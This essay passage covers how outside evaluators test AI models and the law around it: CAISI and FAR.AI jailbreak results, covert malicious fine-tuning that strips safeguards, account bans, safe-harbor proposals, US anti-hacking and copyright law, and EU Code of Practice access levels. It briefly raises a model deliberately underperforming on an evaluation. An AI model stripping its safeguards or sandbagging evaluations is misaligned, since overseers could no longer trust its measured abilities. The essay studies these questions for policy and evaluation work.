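Evaluators of an open-weight model don't have to negotiate any of this. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the weights on local computers instead of using DeepSeek's service, so DeepSeek could not close CAISI's account or require approval of its text. When CAISI used a common technique for getting past safeguards, the most secure of the three models complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests,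 compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison.

CAISI had not altered the weights, so this result applies to a business that installs the model itself. It may not apply to DeepSeek's own app, which could have extra filters. CAISI was also not a neutral tester. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose Secretary presented the findings as proof that "American AI dominates". But a sceptic can download the same weights and repeat the tests that use public questions, which guards against bias better than assurances from either side.

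When a tester runs the weights independently, the developer can object that the tester set them up wrongly. To rule out such errors when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used the settings DeepSeek recommended and first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test. It then found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, whereas on the tests DeepSeek chose, it was level with models only two months old.

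Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October 2026, is a harder case because the company says it limited the model's abilities before publishing the weights. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data but kept general programming, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). In Moonshot's in-house test on real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3% (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). The cuts cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 points).

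Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of the research organisation FAR.AI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and with up to 99.4% when they used a short text to get around its training (*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, 2026). In December Britain's AI Security Institute found that it matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three simulated company networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). On one network Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos in two (Data Governance Signal, *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*), a difference far too small to rank them.

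These figures don't measure how much training it would take to restore the missing skills, which only fine-tuning can show. Evidence from other models is mixed. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data that went into gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had the full amount. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, reports that much stricter filtering made small models more resistant to later training on dangerous material.

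Anyone may try the experiment on Kimi, but few people can afford the hardware. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up roughly 1.5 terabytes at about 4.25 bits each, so holding them requires 19 such processors before any training starts. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about the same size.

### What contracts and licences allow

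Customers of a closed model never receive the weights, but some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer supplies examples, the company trains a private copy of the model on its own computers, and the customer sends questions to that copy. Customers usually do this to teach a model a firm's writing style or a specialised task. The company can inspect the examples and reject them, and OpenAI's usage policies have barred customers from getting around its safeguards unless OpenAI supports the work. Fine-tuning through such services can still weaken a model's safeguards. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi, Wei and colleagues used OpenAI's service to alter GPT-4 with examples that each looked harmless, and the resulting model followed harmful instructions 99% of the time.

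Evaluators with special access, sometimes to helpful-only models, work under stricter contracts. In the excerpts OpenAI has published, an unreleased model's outputs are confidential, and the evaluator needs written approval before publishing anything based on them. One excerpt makes an exception for noncommercial research on the publicly available version. An evaluator under those terms would still need OpenAI's consent to report what the model did with its safeguards removed.

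An open-weight model's licence can also restrict testing, and licences vary widely. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose. People who pass on a changed version must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark what they changed. OpenAI added a short usage policy that requires little more than obeying the law. A university could therefore remove the model's refusals, measure the result and publish it without asking OpenAI for permission. Moonshot used a modified version of the similarly permissive MIT licence for Kimi K3, according to Forkast (2026).

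Meta's Llama licence also permits modification, but with more conditions. Anyone who distributes a model built on Llama must put "Llama" at the start of its name, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. The licence also incorporates a list of forbidden uses, which since Llama 3.2 in 2024 has included intentionally removing safety measures. Read literally, this would forbid repeating the first half of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment on a Llama model, even if a university did it in a secure laboratory.

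A third type of licence, often called a Responsible AI License, allows modification but forbids particular harmful uses, and requires anyone who shares a modified model to impose the same limits. An international group of researchers released BLOOM, a large language model, under one of these licences in 2022. The licences mostly restrict what people do with a model and contain little about testing it. A researcher who trains a model to answer dangerous questions, and shows the answers to nobody, is probably not doing what the licences were written to prevent, but has no explicit exemption.

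A ban on removing a model's safeguards mainly stops people who comply with licences. Criminals will ignore it, but a university's lawyers may stop researchers from testing the model, so the public will probably learn less about what criminals can do with it. Meta and other companies with such terms could avoid this by adding an exception for safety testing that keeps the altered weights private.

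### When results from an altered model are fair

A developer can object that an altered model is not its product, and this is correct when the question is about ordinary use. A hospital that installs gpt-oss as released gets a model that refuses to discuss biological weapons, and the altered model's score doesn't show how safely the released model will answer a nurse. The objection is also strong for a closed model with well-guarded weights and no fine-tuning service, because only the developer's staff or someone who stole the weights could run an altered version. Testing an altered version may still help the developer decide how much to spend on guarding the weights, but the result would be misleading in a comparison of products.

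A subtler version of the complaint is that, with enough new training material, an evaluator may be measuring the effect of the material more than the model, since the same training might have made any model dangerous. Evaluators can check this by giving a rival model the same training. OpenAI did not have the capacity to do this for every model in its comparison. This gave gpt-oss a scoring advantage over the models that did not get the training, which strengthens the conclusion that its release added little to what was already available.

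Evaluators usually reply that testing an altered model puts a bound on the worst case, which is the right thing to measure when the weights are public. But this is only a lower bound, as in tests that vary the inputs, because a better attempt might succeed where the evaluator's failed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their scaffolds were simple, and they had not put back the dangerous knowledge that OpenAI filtered out of the original training data.

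OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss depended on a negative result of this kind. The decision was reasonable in August 2025 because OpenAI had used its best training methods, which few attackers could have matched. The result becomes less reassuring as those methods spread and improve, since the released weights stay public and unchanged. An attacker also may not have to do all the work. METR notes that OpenAI's scenario left out the possibility that a biology start-up would retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own purposes and then publish the new weights for others to build on.

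## Banned accounts, anti-hacking law and the proposed safe harbor

Anyone can download gpt-oss and alter it in private, but someone who wants to test a closed system needs an account, which the company can shut down. Midjourney, which sells a program that makes images from written descriptions, repeatedly shut down accounts belonging to Reid Southen, an artist who works on film designs. In late 2023, Southen and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, were documenting the program's near-copies of film images.

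They published their results in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2024. Some of the pictures matched frames from well-known films almost exactly. Southen got some of these without naming a film, in some cases by entering only the word "screencap", so users could receive a copy without asking for one.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that Midjourney suspended the artist Southen's account several times without warning or explanation. Midjourney gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop banned users from returning. Southen is one of the paper's 23 authors, so the report is partly his own testimony.

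Midjourney could argue that Southen was breaking its rules on copyright. Its terms warned that if users knowingly infringed someone's rights and cost the company money, "we're going to come find You". But a test for copying succeeds only if it produces a copy, so a rule like this covers testers as well as pirates unless the company makes an exception for research. The bans made it slower and more expensive to collect more examples, but they had no bearing on whether the finding was true. In June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney over images of their characters.

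### What terms of service forbid

A company's usage policy lists what people may not do with its systems. The terms of service make that policy part of a contract, so breaking the policy also breaks the contract. Most policies forbid requests for material such as malware, hate speech and weapons instructions, and many also forbid attempts to get around safeguards. Red teaming requires these acts, because a tester who wants to find out whether a chatbot will write a racist speech has to ask it for one. The request may break the policy even if the chatbot refuses.

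Companies can also extend their rules to cover a newly published test. In November 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that ChatGPT would reveal passages of its training data when asked to repeat a single word forever. They had told OpenAI about the flaw and waited 90 days before publishing. Within days of publication, ChatGPT was warning people who made this request that they might be violating its terms. Few ordinary users would mind not being able to do this, but the warning also applied to anyone checking whether OpenAI had fixed the flaw.

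Other terms discourage people from using what they find. According to Longpre and colleagues, Meta's Llama 2 licence ended a user's access if they relied on the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

### Seven developers compared

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers in early 2024. All seven had a usage policy, but they differed in how they treated people who broke it.

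| Developer and system | Legal protection for testers | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave some reason for a block | Had an appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4) | Security research and, from January 2024, some research on models | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic (Claude 2) | Security research only, at its sole discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Meta (Llama 2) | Security research only, at its sole discretion | No | No | No |
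| Google (Gemini) | None listed | No | Yes | No |
| Inflection (Pi) | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney (version 6) | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere (Command) | Allowed stress testing but made no explicit legal promise | No | No | No |

No developer did all of the last three things. Midjourney had an appeals process but did not tell users what they had done wrong, so they had little basis for an appeal. The paper is inconsistent about Google, since its text credits the company with some protection for security research. OpenAI widened its protection after reading an early draft, but the wording was still unclear. When Longpre and colleagues emailed to ask what the usage policy allowed researchers to do, OpenAI did not reply.

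"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that researchers lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders cannot check how many suspensions there were or whether the companies had good reasons for them.

The evidence that such policies discourage research comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues. Some said they chose milder attacks than they would have liked, or shared their findings only with friends. Others believed that knowing someone at OpenAI helped an application for research access. As the paper acknowledges, this sample leaves out people who gave up or never started, so it cannot show how much research the policies prevented. The paper also says that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

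Most of the red teaming the authors knew of used either Llama models, which researchers could run on their own computers, or OpenAI's models. If that was typical, the public knew least about systems whose developers were strict or had attracted little attention.

### A legal safe harbor and a technical one

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise researchers protection from both lawsuits and account bans. Researchers need both protections, because with only one they could still be sued or lose the account their work depends on.

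Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows the company's disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorized under computer-crime law, bring no copyright claim for bypassing its protective measures, and waive any terms of service that forbid the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

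In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, and would avoid harming users or disrupting the service. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. That delay suits software that stays in use for years better than it suits AI models, which a developer may retire before the 90 days are up.

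The technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts. A company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, and would restore any account it had wrongly suspended. The company could not refuse research for fear of embarrassing results. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which published a summary by some of the paper's authors, adds that rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time, can also obstruct a test.

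Both promises depend on who decides what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic had reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision, which weakened their promises because a company that disliked a finding could decide that the research had been in bad faith. Longpre and colleagues proposed judging researchers' conduct against published rules. A court could settle disputes over the legal safe harbor, and they wanted independent reviewers for decisions about accounts.

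A company can offer a legal safe harbor by giving up its own right to sue, but it cannot prevent a criminal prosecution. In some places it is a crime to generate certain images, including sexual images of children, even to test whether a system will produce them. Longpre and colleagues therefore also asked governments for guidelines and, where appropriate, protection for such tests.

### When a researcher looks like an attacker

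Developers object that they cannot tell a researcher from an attacker. A criminal who wants a phishing email and a researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will write one may type the same words, open new accounts and try hundreds of variations. If a company declined to ban any account whose owner claimed to be a researcher, criminals would make the same claim. Longpre and colleagues accept that this is the main difficulty with the technical safe harbor.

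The first proposal is for universities, government bodies or non-profits to vet researchers in advance. The University of Michigan already did something similar for researchers who wanted data on Meta's social media users. Each institution would have its own keys to the AI system, so a company could trace misuse to the institution that had approved the user. The company would not have to vet everyone itself, but it could still choose to work only with friendly institutions.

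Their second answer combines registration with appeals. Before starting, a researcher files a form that gives the account, the people involved, the timetable and the forbidden topics the work will touch. If the company's monitoring later flags the account, the company checks three things:

- whether the account belongs to someone at a recognised research institution
- whether the violations fit the topics and dates on the form
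- whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules, for instance by publishing a flaw without reporting it first

Suppose a student registers a study of election misinformation for March to May. If the company flags her account in April, her form would account for fake news stories but not for questions about nerve agents. The company could still suspend an account that passed all three checks, but it would have to give its reasons to the student's supervisor or institution. She could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision within about 30 days.

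The disclosure rules help separate good-faith researchers from attackers because an attacker has no reason to report a flaw. A criminal who registered under a false name would have to obtain an institution's backing and keep to the stated topics, which is more trouble than opening an ordinary account. Registration would not stop a dishonest person who already worked at a university, but the present rules do not stop such a person either.

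The institutional requirement is a weakness. Southen, the paper's main example of an unfair ban, tested Midjourney as a working artist, so he might well have failed the first check. An independent body could solve this by registering individuals based on a plan and earlier work.

Registration could also make a test less valid. Registering tells the company which account will run the test, on what subject and when, so the company could make its system answer that account more cautiously than it answers customers. A university could reduce this risk by keeping the registration forms sealed until the company flagged an account.

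Longpre and colleagues admit that their proposal needs a fuller answer to its critics and more evidence about its effects. Companies also have to protect trade secrets, which becomes harder as more people get access.

### What American law says about testing

The legal risk depends on what a tester does. Suppose a graduate student pays for a chatbot account and uses a role-play prompt to get past its safeguards. The company suspends her account, so she opens another with a different email address and then publishes her results.

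A student who tests an AI system in ways the company's terms forbid has probably broken her contract, and the company can close her account. It can also sue, but it would normally have to prove that the breach cost it money, and a few hundred prompts from a paying customer cost very little. The threat of a lawsuit may be enough to deter her, since students can rarely afford a lawyer. Longpre and colleagues point to social media, where more than 100 researchers said in 2023 that they had stopped studying X, some for fear that its owner, Elon Musk, would sue.

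The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is more serious because a violation can be a crime. It forbids people to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed the access they have. Companies can also sue under the act if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year, and the cost of investigating what happened can count toward that amount. For years, prosecutors and companies argued that people exceeded their authorized access if they broke the owner's rules for using a computer.

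The Supreme Court rejected much of that argument in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had accepted money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His job allowed him to use the database, but not for that purpose. The court ruled by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorized access. It held that people exceed authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, not when they use permitted access for a bad reason.

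This ruling helps the student defend her use of her first account, because the company had allowed her to send prompts, even though it prohibited the kind she sent. Her defense would be weaker if a prompt made the chatbot reveal another customer's conversation, because the company could argue that she had entered an area that was off limits to her. The court also left open whether only a technical barrier can make an area off limits or whether a contract can too.

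The second account is riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it. A chatbot company could argue that suspending the student was also an order to stay out. Southen's new accounts at Midjourney could have raised the same question.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy defines such research as testing for, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the findings mainly to make people safer. It doesn't stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting under its own laws.

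Many AI tests also have little to do with security in the usual sense. If the student tested whether the chatbot gives worse medical advice to women, she might struggle to call the problem a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the security company HackerOne, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne asked the department how the policy applied to AI, but had received no further guidance by January 2026.

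The last law that might affect the student is section 1201 of US copyright law, which Congress added in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The section generally forbids people to "circumvent a technological measure" that controls access to a copyrighted work (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024), so someone who breaks a digital lock can violate it without copying anything. Congress was thinking of measures such as the encryption on film discs, but software is a copyrighted work too. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the Copyright Office's advice, grants temporary exemptions, and one of them already covers good-faith security research.

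### The petition for an AI research exemption

In June 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office for an exemption that would let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. The proposal grew to cover research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. A group of academics supported it, as did the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection of security research. The Justice Department and members of Congress also wrote to the office in favour of protecting AI research.

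Longpre, Cohen and Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council testified at a U.S. Copyright Office hearing in April 2024. Representatives of copyright owners and of the organisations that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption also testified.

The office refused the exemption that October, IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. It agreed that red teaming was valuable, but it can grant an exemption only where section 1201 itself is what stands in people's way, and it concluded that for most of this research it was not. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the office said that three common techniques do not break the section by themselves:

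- using prompts to get past a system's safeguards
- opening a new account after a ban
- getting around a limit on how quickly a user can send requests

In an article Geiger co-wrote, the center called this good news because researchers can now cite the office's view if a company threatens them under section 1201. Geiger had campaigned for the exemption and had some reason to present the refusal as a partial victory, but he is right on this point. The graduate student faces little risk under section 1201 for either her prompts or her second account. She still faces risk under the CFAA, and the office's view of copyright law does not settle what counts as authorized access.

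The refusal also means that Section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for research that is not about security. If a phone app contains an encrypted model, the existing exemption may cover a researcher who decrypts it to look for security holes, but may not cover one who decrypts it to test for racial bias.

The U.S. Copyright Office has begun the next round of exemptions, which will apply from October 2027 to October 2030, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. On October 28, 2026, the office said it intended to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. It sorted the petitions for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until December 7 to submit evidence, and opponents have until February 22, 2027.

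Gayed (2026) writes in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, an article for investors, that the office intends to renew the exemption for security research, among others. Gayed names six of the ten classes, which concern captions, disc playback, smart televisions, video games (two classes) and repair. None is about AI research, though one of the other four could be. The office also confirmed that an existing exemption lets academics at non-profit institutions break digital locks to compile training data for AI models. Academics therefore have clearer permission to break a lock to train a model than to test one for bias.

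### OpenAI's claim that The New York Times hacked ChatGPT

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train their models. It attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages of its articles almost word for word. The newspaper had typically obtained these by giving the model the beginning of an article and letting it continue.

OpenAI replied in a court filing in February 2024 that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". It said the results had taken tens of thousands of attempts, with deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use and exploited a bug. It added that normal people do not use its products this way. The newspaper's lawyer answered that what OpenAI called hacking was simply using its products to look for evidence of copying.

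The word "hack" covers two complaints, that the examples are not valid evidence and that the testing was not permitted. The first has some merit. If ChatGPT reproduces a passage only after thousands of attempts, few readers will cancel a newspaper subscription to get the articles free, so the examples are weak evidence of lost sales. But they are strong evidence that the model was trained on the articles, because a model cannot reproduce long passages of text that was not in its training data. The number of attempts and any breach of the terms of use hardly affect that conclusion.

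OpenAI asked the court to dismiss only some of the newspaper's claims, mainly for reasons other than its accusation that this research was hacking, such as that the newspaper had waited too long to bring them. Longpre and colleagues overstate the accusation's role when they write that OpenAI tried to have the lawsuit dismissed on that ground. OpenAI did not sue the newspaper under the CFAA. In April 2025 the judge let most of the copyright claims go ahead.

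The accusation still matters to other testers. The *Times* could afford to dispute it in court, but a freelance artist who received the same accusation in a lawyer's letter might delete the results. Under the proposed legal safe harbor, OpenAI would have had to treat such a test as authorized if the tester followed the disclosure rules. The newspaper might not have qualified even then, because it was collecting evidence for a lawsuit, and the proposal is unclear about whether that counts as public-interest research.

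### Current terms and HackerOne's framework

The large developers now allow some adversarial testing, but mostly by people they have chosen or through programmes they run. OpenAI invites hackers acting in good faith to report security flaws and pays for some reports. People apply to join its red-teaming network, and OpenAI decides which members to use on each project. CyberScoop reported in January 2026 that some members are asked for as little as five to ten hours of work a year. Researchers can apply to a separate programme for work on safety and misuse.

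Anthropic's usage policy forbids jailbreaking without the company's permission. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) encourages good-faith security research, but according to CyberScoop, researchers must test only to find a reportable vulnerability and may do no more than they need to prove that it exists. They must also notify Anthropic before they tell anyone else. Anthropic says that it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. These terms suit someone who has found a way into a customer database better than a researcher who needs thousands of answers to measure how often a model gives bad advice, since one bad answer would prove that the flaw exists.

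Google's terms of service, revised in May 2024, ban jailbreaking and adversarial prompting except in Google's own safety and bug-testing programmes. xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, issued an acceptable use policy in January 2025 that lets people get around safeguards only if they belong to an official red team or otherwise have the company's approval. Meta's Llama licence has forbidden users to remove safety measures since 2024. Southen could not have used any of these exceptions without first asking the company he was about to criticise.

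HackerOne runs programmes through which companies invite outsiders to look for flaws. In January 2026 it offered its customers a standard promise called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. According to HackerOne (2026), a company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, not to sue over it, and to make limited exceptions to its terms of service. The company also agrees to support researchers if someone else sues them over authorized work. The promise covers unintended outputs and ways around safeguards as well as ordinary security flaws.

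This is close to the legal safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed, and it improves on the "sole discretion" clauses because HackerOne's guidance tells companies not to decide alone whether research was in good faith. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to common best practice, and the company may not withdraw its protection afterwards. But HackerOne provides no independent judge for such disputes, and the commitments it lists do not include restoring a suspended account.

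The promise applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Suppose a bank builds a customer-service chatbot on an OpenAI model. The bank can authorize tests of its chatbot, but every prompt a tester sends also reaches OpenAI's model, and the bank cannot waive OpenAI's rules.

HackerOne's announcement does not name any company that has adopted the framework. It lists Anthropic, General Motors and the US Department of Defense as HackerOne customers, but customers have to opt in to the AI framework separately. HackerOne's older safe harbor, for ordinary security research, is switched on by default for new programmes. A badge on a company's HackerOne page shows researchers whether it has adopted either one.

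Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills on advanced AI from seven states, including four bills that had become law. None made researchers liable for anything, but none gave a safe harbor to security researchers who use AI models in their work. Disclose.io, which campaigns for such protection, predicts that the bills will affect researchers indirectly, because developers with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks have one more reason to refuse ambiguous requests. Developers were already refusing such requests before the bills existed. The US also has no equivalent of the protection that the EU's code of practice gives outside evaluators.

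### Reporting flaws that several companies share

A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually reports it to the developer, but AI flaws often affect several companies, because a prompt that gets past one model's safeguards may also work on rival models. Under Anthropic's policy, a researcher who found such a prompt while testing Claude would have to notify Anthropic before warning OpenAI or Google.

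*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which Longpre and a larger group published in March 2025, proposes three remedies. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow common rules of engagement. Developers would accept reports about any kind of flaw, not only security flaws, and would protect the people who sent them. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company that the flaw might affect. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), had made a similar case for protecting researchers a month earlier. It noted that few companies actively protected them.

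On the standard form, testers give the version of the system and describe the flaw in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. This makes it harder for a developer to reply that the tester used the wrong configuration. A shared centre would be harder to run because it would hold working attacks on flaws that companies had not yet fixed, and criminals would want to steal them. Software security already has such centres, which manage the risk by limiting who sees a report before a fix is ready. Managing the risk is harder with an open-weight model because a fix doesn't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

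## The EU Code of Practice and how much access evaluators need

Researchers who test closed models from American companies mostly depend on promises that each company writes itself. In the European Union, developers can sign a common set of promises, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which covers outside testing and protections for the testers. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025.

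Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the AI Act, which puts extra duties on those whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a developer can show that it meets those duties by following the Code, and one that doesn't sign must show it some other way. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would be affected, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the part of the Code that deals with these duties.

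### When developers must use outside evaluators

Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the Code must assess four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Its own staff test the model, and qualified outside evaluators must test it too, with two exceptions.

The developer can skip outside testing if the new model is no riskier than a "safe reference model", which can be a model that was on sale before the Code came out or one that has been through the full assessment. The new model's scores on tests of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question must be at most negligibly higher, and the developer must know of no other reason to think it riskier. This exemption would often cover a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, but not a flagship that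 clearly beats its predecessor.

A developer may also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter a good deal because evaluators must meet demanding conditions. They need expertise in the particular risk, secure systems, and an agreement to protect trade secrets. They must also be independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management. On a strict reading, a firm that earns most of its income from one developer's fees could not test that developer's models, and the developer could more easily claim that nobody was available.

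### What counts as appropriate access

The Code entitles outside evaluators to "adequate" access, information, time and computing. Adequate access includes, "as appropriate":

- the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model
- the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers
- logits, the raw scores the model gives to each possible next word
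- activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text
- gradients, which show how the output would change if any of those numbers changed slightly

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means whatever developers of models with systemic risk accept as best at the time, so the standard depends partly on the companies that have to meet it. If they all gave outside evaluators a week of access through a chat window, that could arguably count as best practice.

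Other parts of the Code are harder to satisfy. Evaluations must measure the worst case by drawing out at least as much of the model's ability as a realistic attacker could. They must also measure ordinary use by matching the tools and scaffold that ordinary users are expected to have. If an attacker could fine-tune the model, an evaluator who is only allowed to send it questions cannot measure the worst case.

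### Free access and protection after release

Once a model is on the market, the Code comes close to the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed. Developers must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version they sell, its chain of thought, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for models no riskier than a safe reference model also applies. Developers choose the evaluators but must publish their selection criteria. They may not train on an evaluator's questions or the model's answers without permission, which helps keep the tests usable on later models.

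Developers also promise no "legal or technical retaliation", including lawsuits and account bans, against these evaluators for testing or for publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, under which the developer can delay publication for at most 30 business days after learning of the findings. That is about six weeks, roughly half the usual 90-day delay in software security. Longer delays are allowed only in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

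The Code's protection is narrower than Longpre and colleagues wanted, because it covers only evaluators the developer has accepted and only models with systemic risk. It would not have helped Reid Southen, the artist Midjourney banned, because Midjourney has not signed the Code and copying film frames is not one of the four risks it specifies.

### Who has signed and what the Commission can enforce

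The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that matters for outside testing. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list either. These four companies must still meet the AI Act's requirements if they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU, but they have not promised evaluators free access or freedom from retaliation.

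The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict its availability, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). On August 24, the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies.

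These powers could let the Commission evaluate AI systems without a developer's invitation, but it may lack the staff to do so often. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs who drafted the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit.

### Three dimensions and three levels of access

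Since the Code leaves "appropriate" open, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to make it concrete in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They separate three aspects of access that people often lump together: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer reveals about it, and how long the evaluator has. They combine these into three levels of access, matched to the three standards in the Code's definition.

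| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer reveals | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Ask questions, read the chain of thought, use a helpful-only version, switch filters on and off | System prompt, topics left out of training, outline of internal tests, safeguards in use | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also fine-tune on its own examples, see the probability of each word, see how filters respond | Also detailed test methods and settings | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
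| AL3 (white-box) | Also read and change activations, use gradients, choose its own training objective, inspect filters directly | Also the make-up of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

Suppose an evaluator hides 100 security flaws in banking software and asks a new model to find them, and the model finds five. With AL1, she can switch to the helpful-only version and read its reasoning. If the reasoning shows a serious attempt that runs out of approaches, she can conclude that the model fails with the prompts and tools she gave it and that refusals are not the cause. A criminal who trained the model further might still succeed.

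With AL2 she can do that training herself. If the score rises only to nine, she can report that this amount of training doesn't bring out the skill, which is much more informative about the worst case. She still may not know whether the model can't find the other 91 or is deliberately underperforming. With AL3 she can look in the activations for signs that the model detects flaws it doesn't report. Finding none would strengthen the case that it can't do the task but wouldn't prove it, because methods for reading activations can give wrong results.

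Word probabilities also help with rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous reply once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has a

0.9999^1,000 ≈ 90%

chance of never seeing it. An evaluator with the probabilities can multiply them together, word by word, and calculate the chance of that exact reply without waiting for it to appear. She has to think of the reply first, however, and the same dangerous content could come in many other wordings.

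The scheme gives developers and evaluators a common vocabulary, but it is less settled than the table suggests. Charnock and colleagues write that AL1 leaves evaluators too little time to repeat tests or design new ones, but their table gives it at least 20 business days. The Code offers 20 days as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods, though they treat it as a required minimum. A developer that allows less time is therefore not automatically in breach, but it should have a reason.

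### The argument that black-box access is not enough

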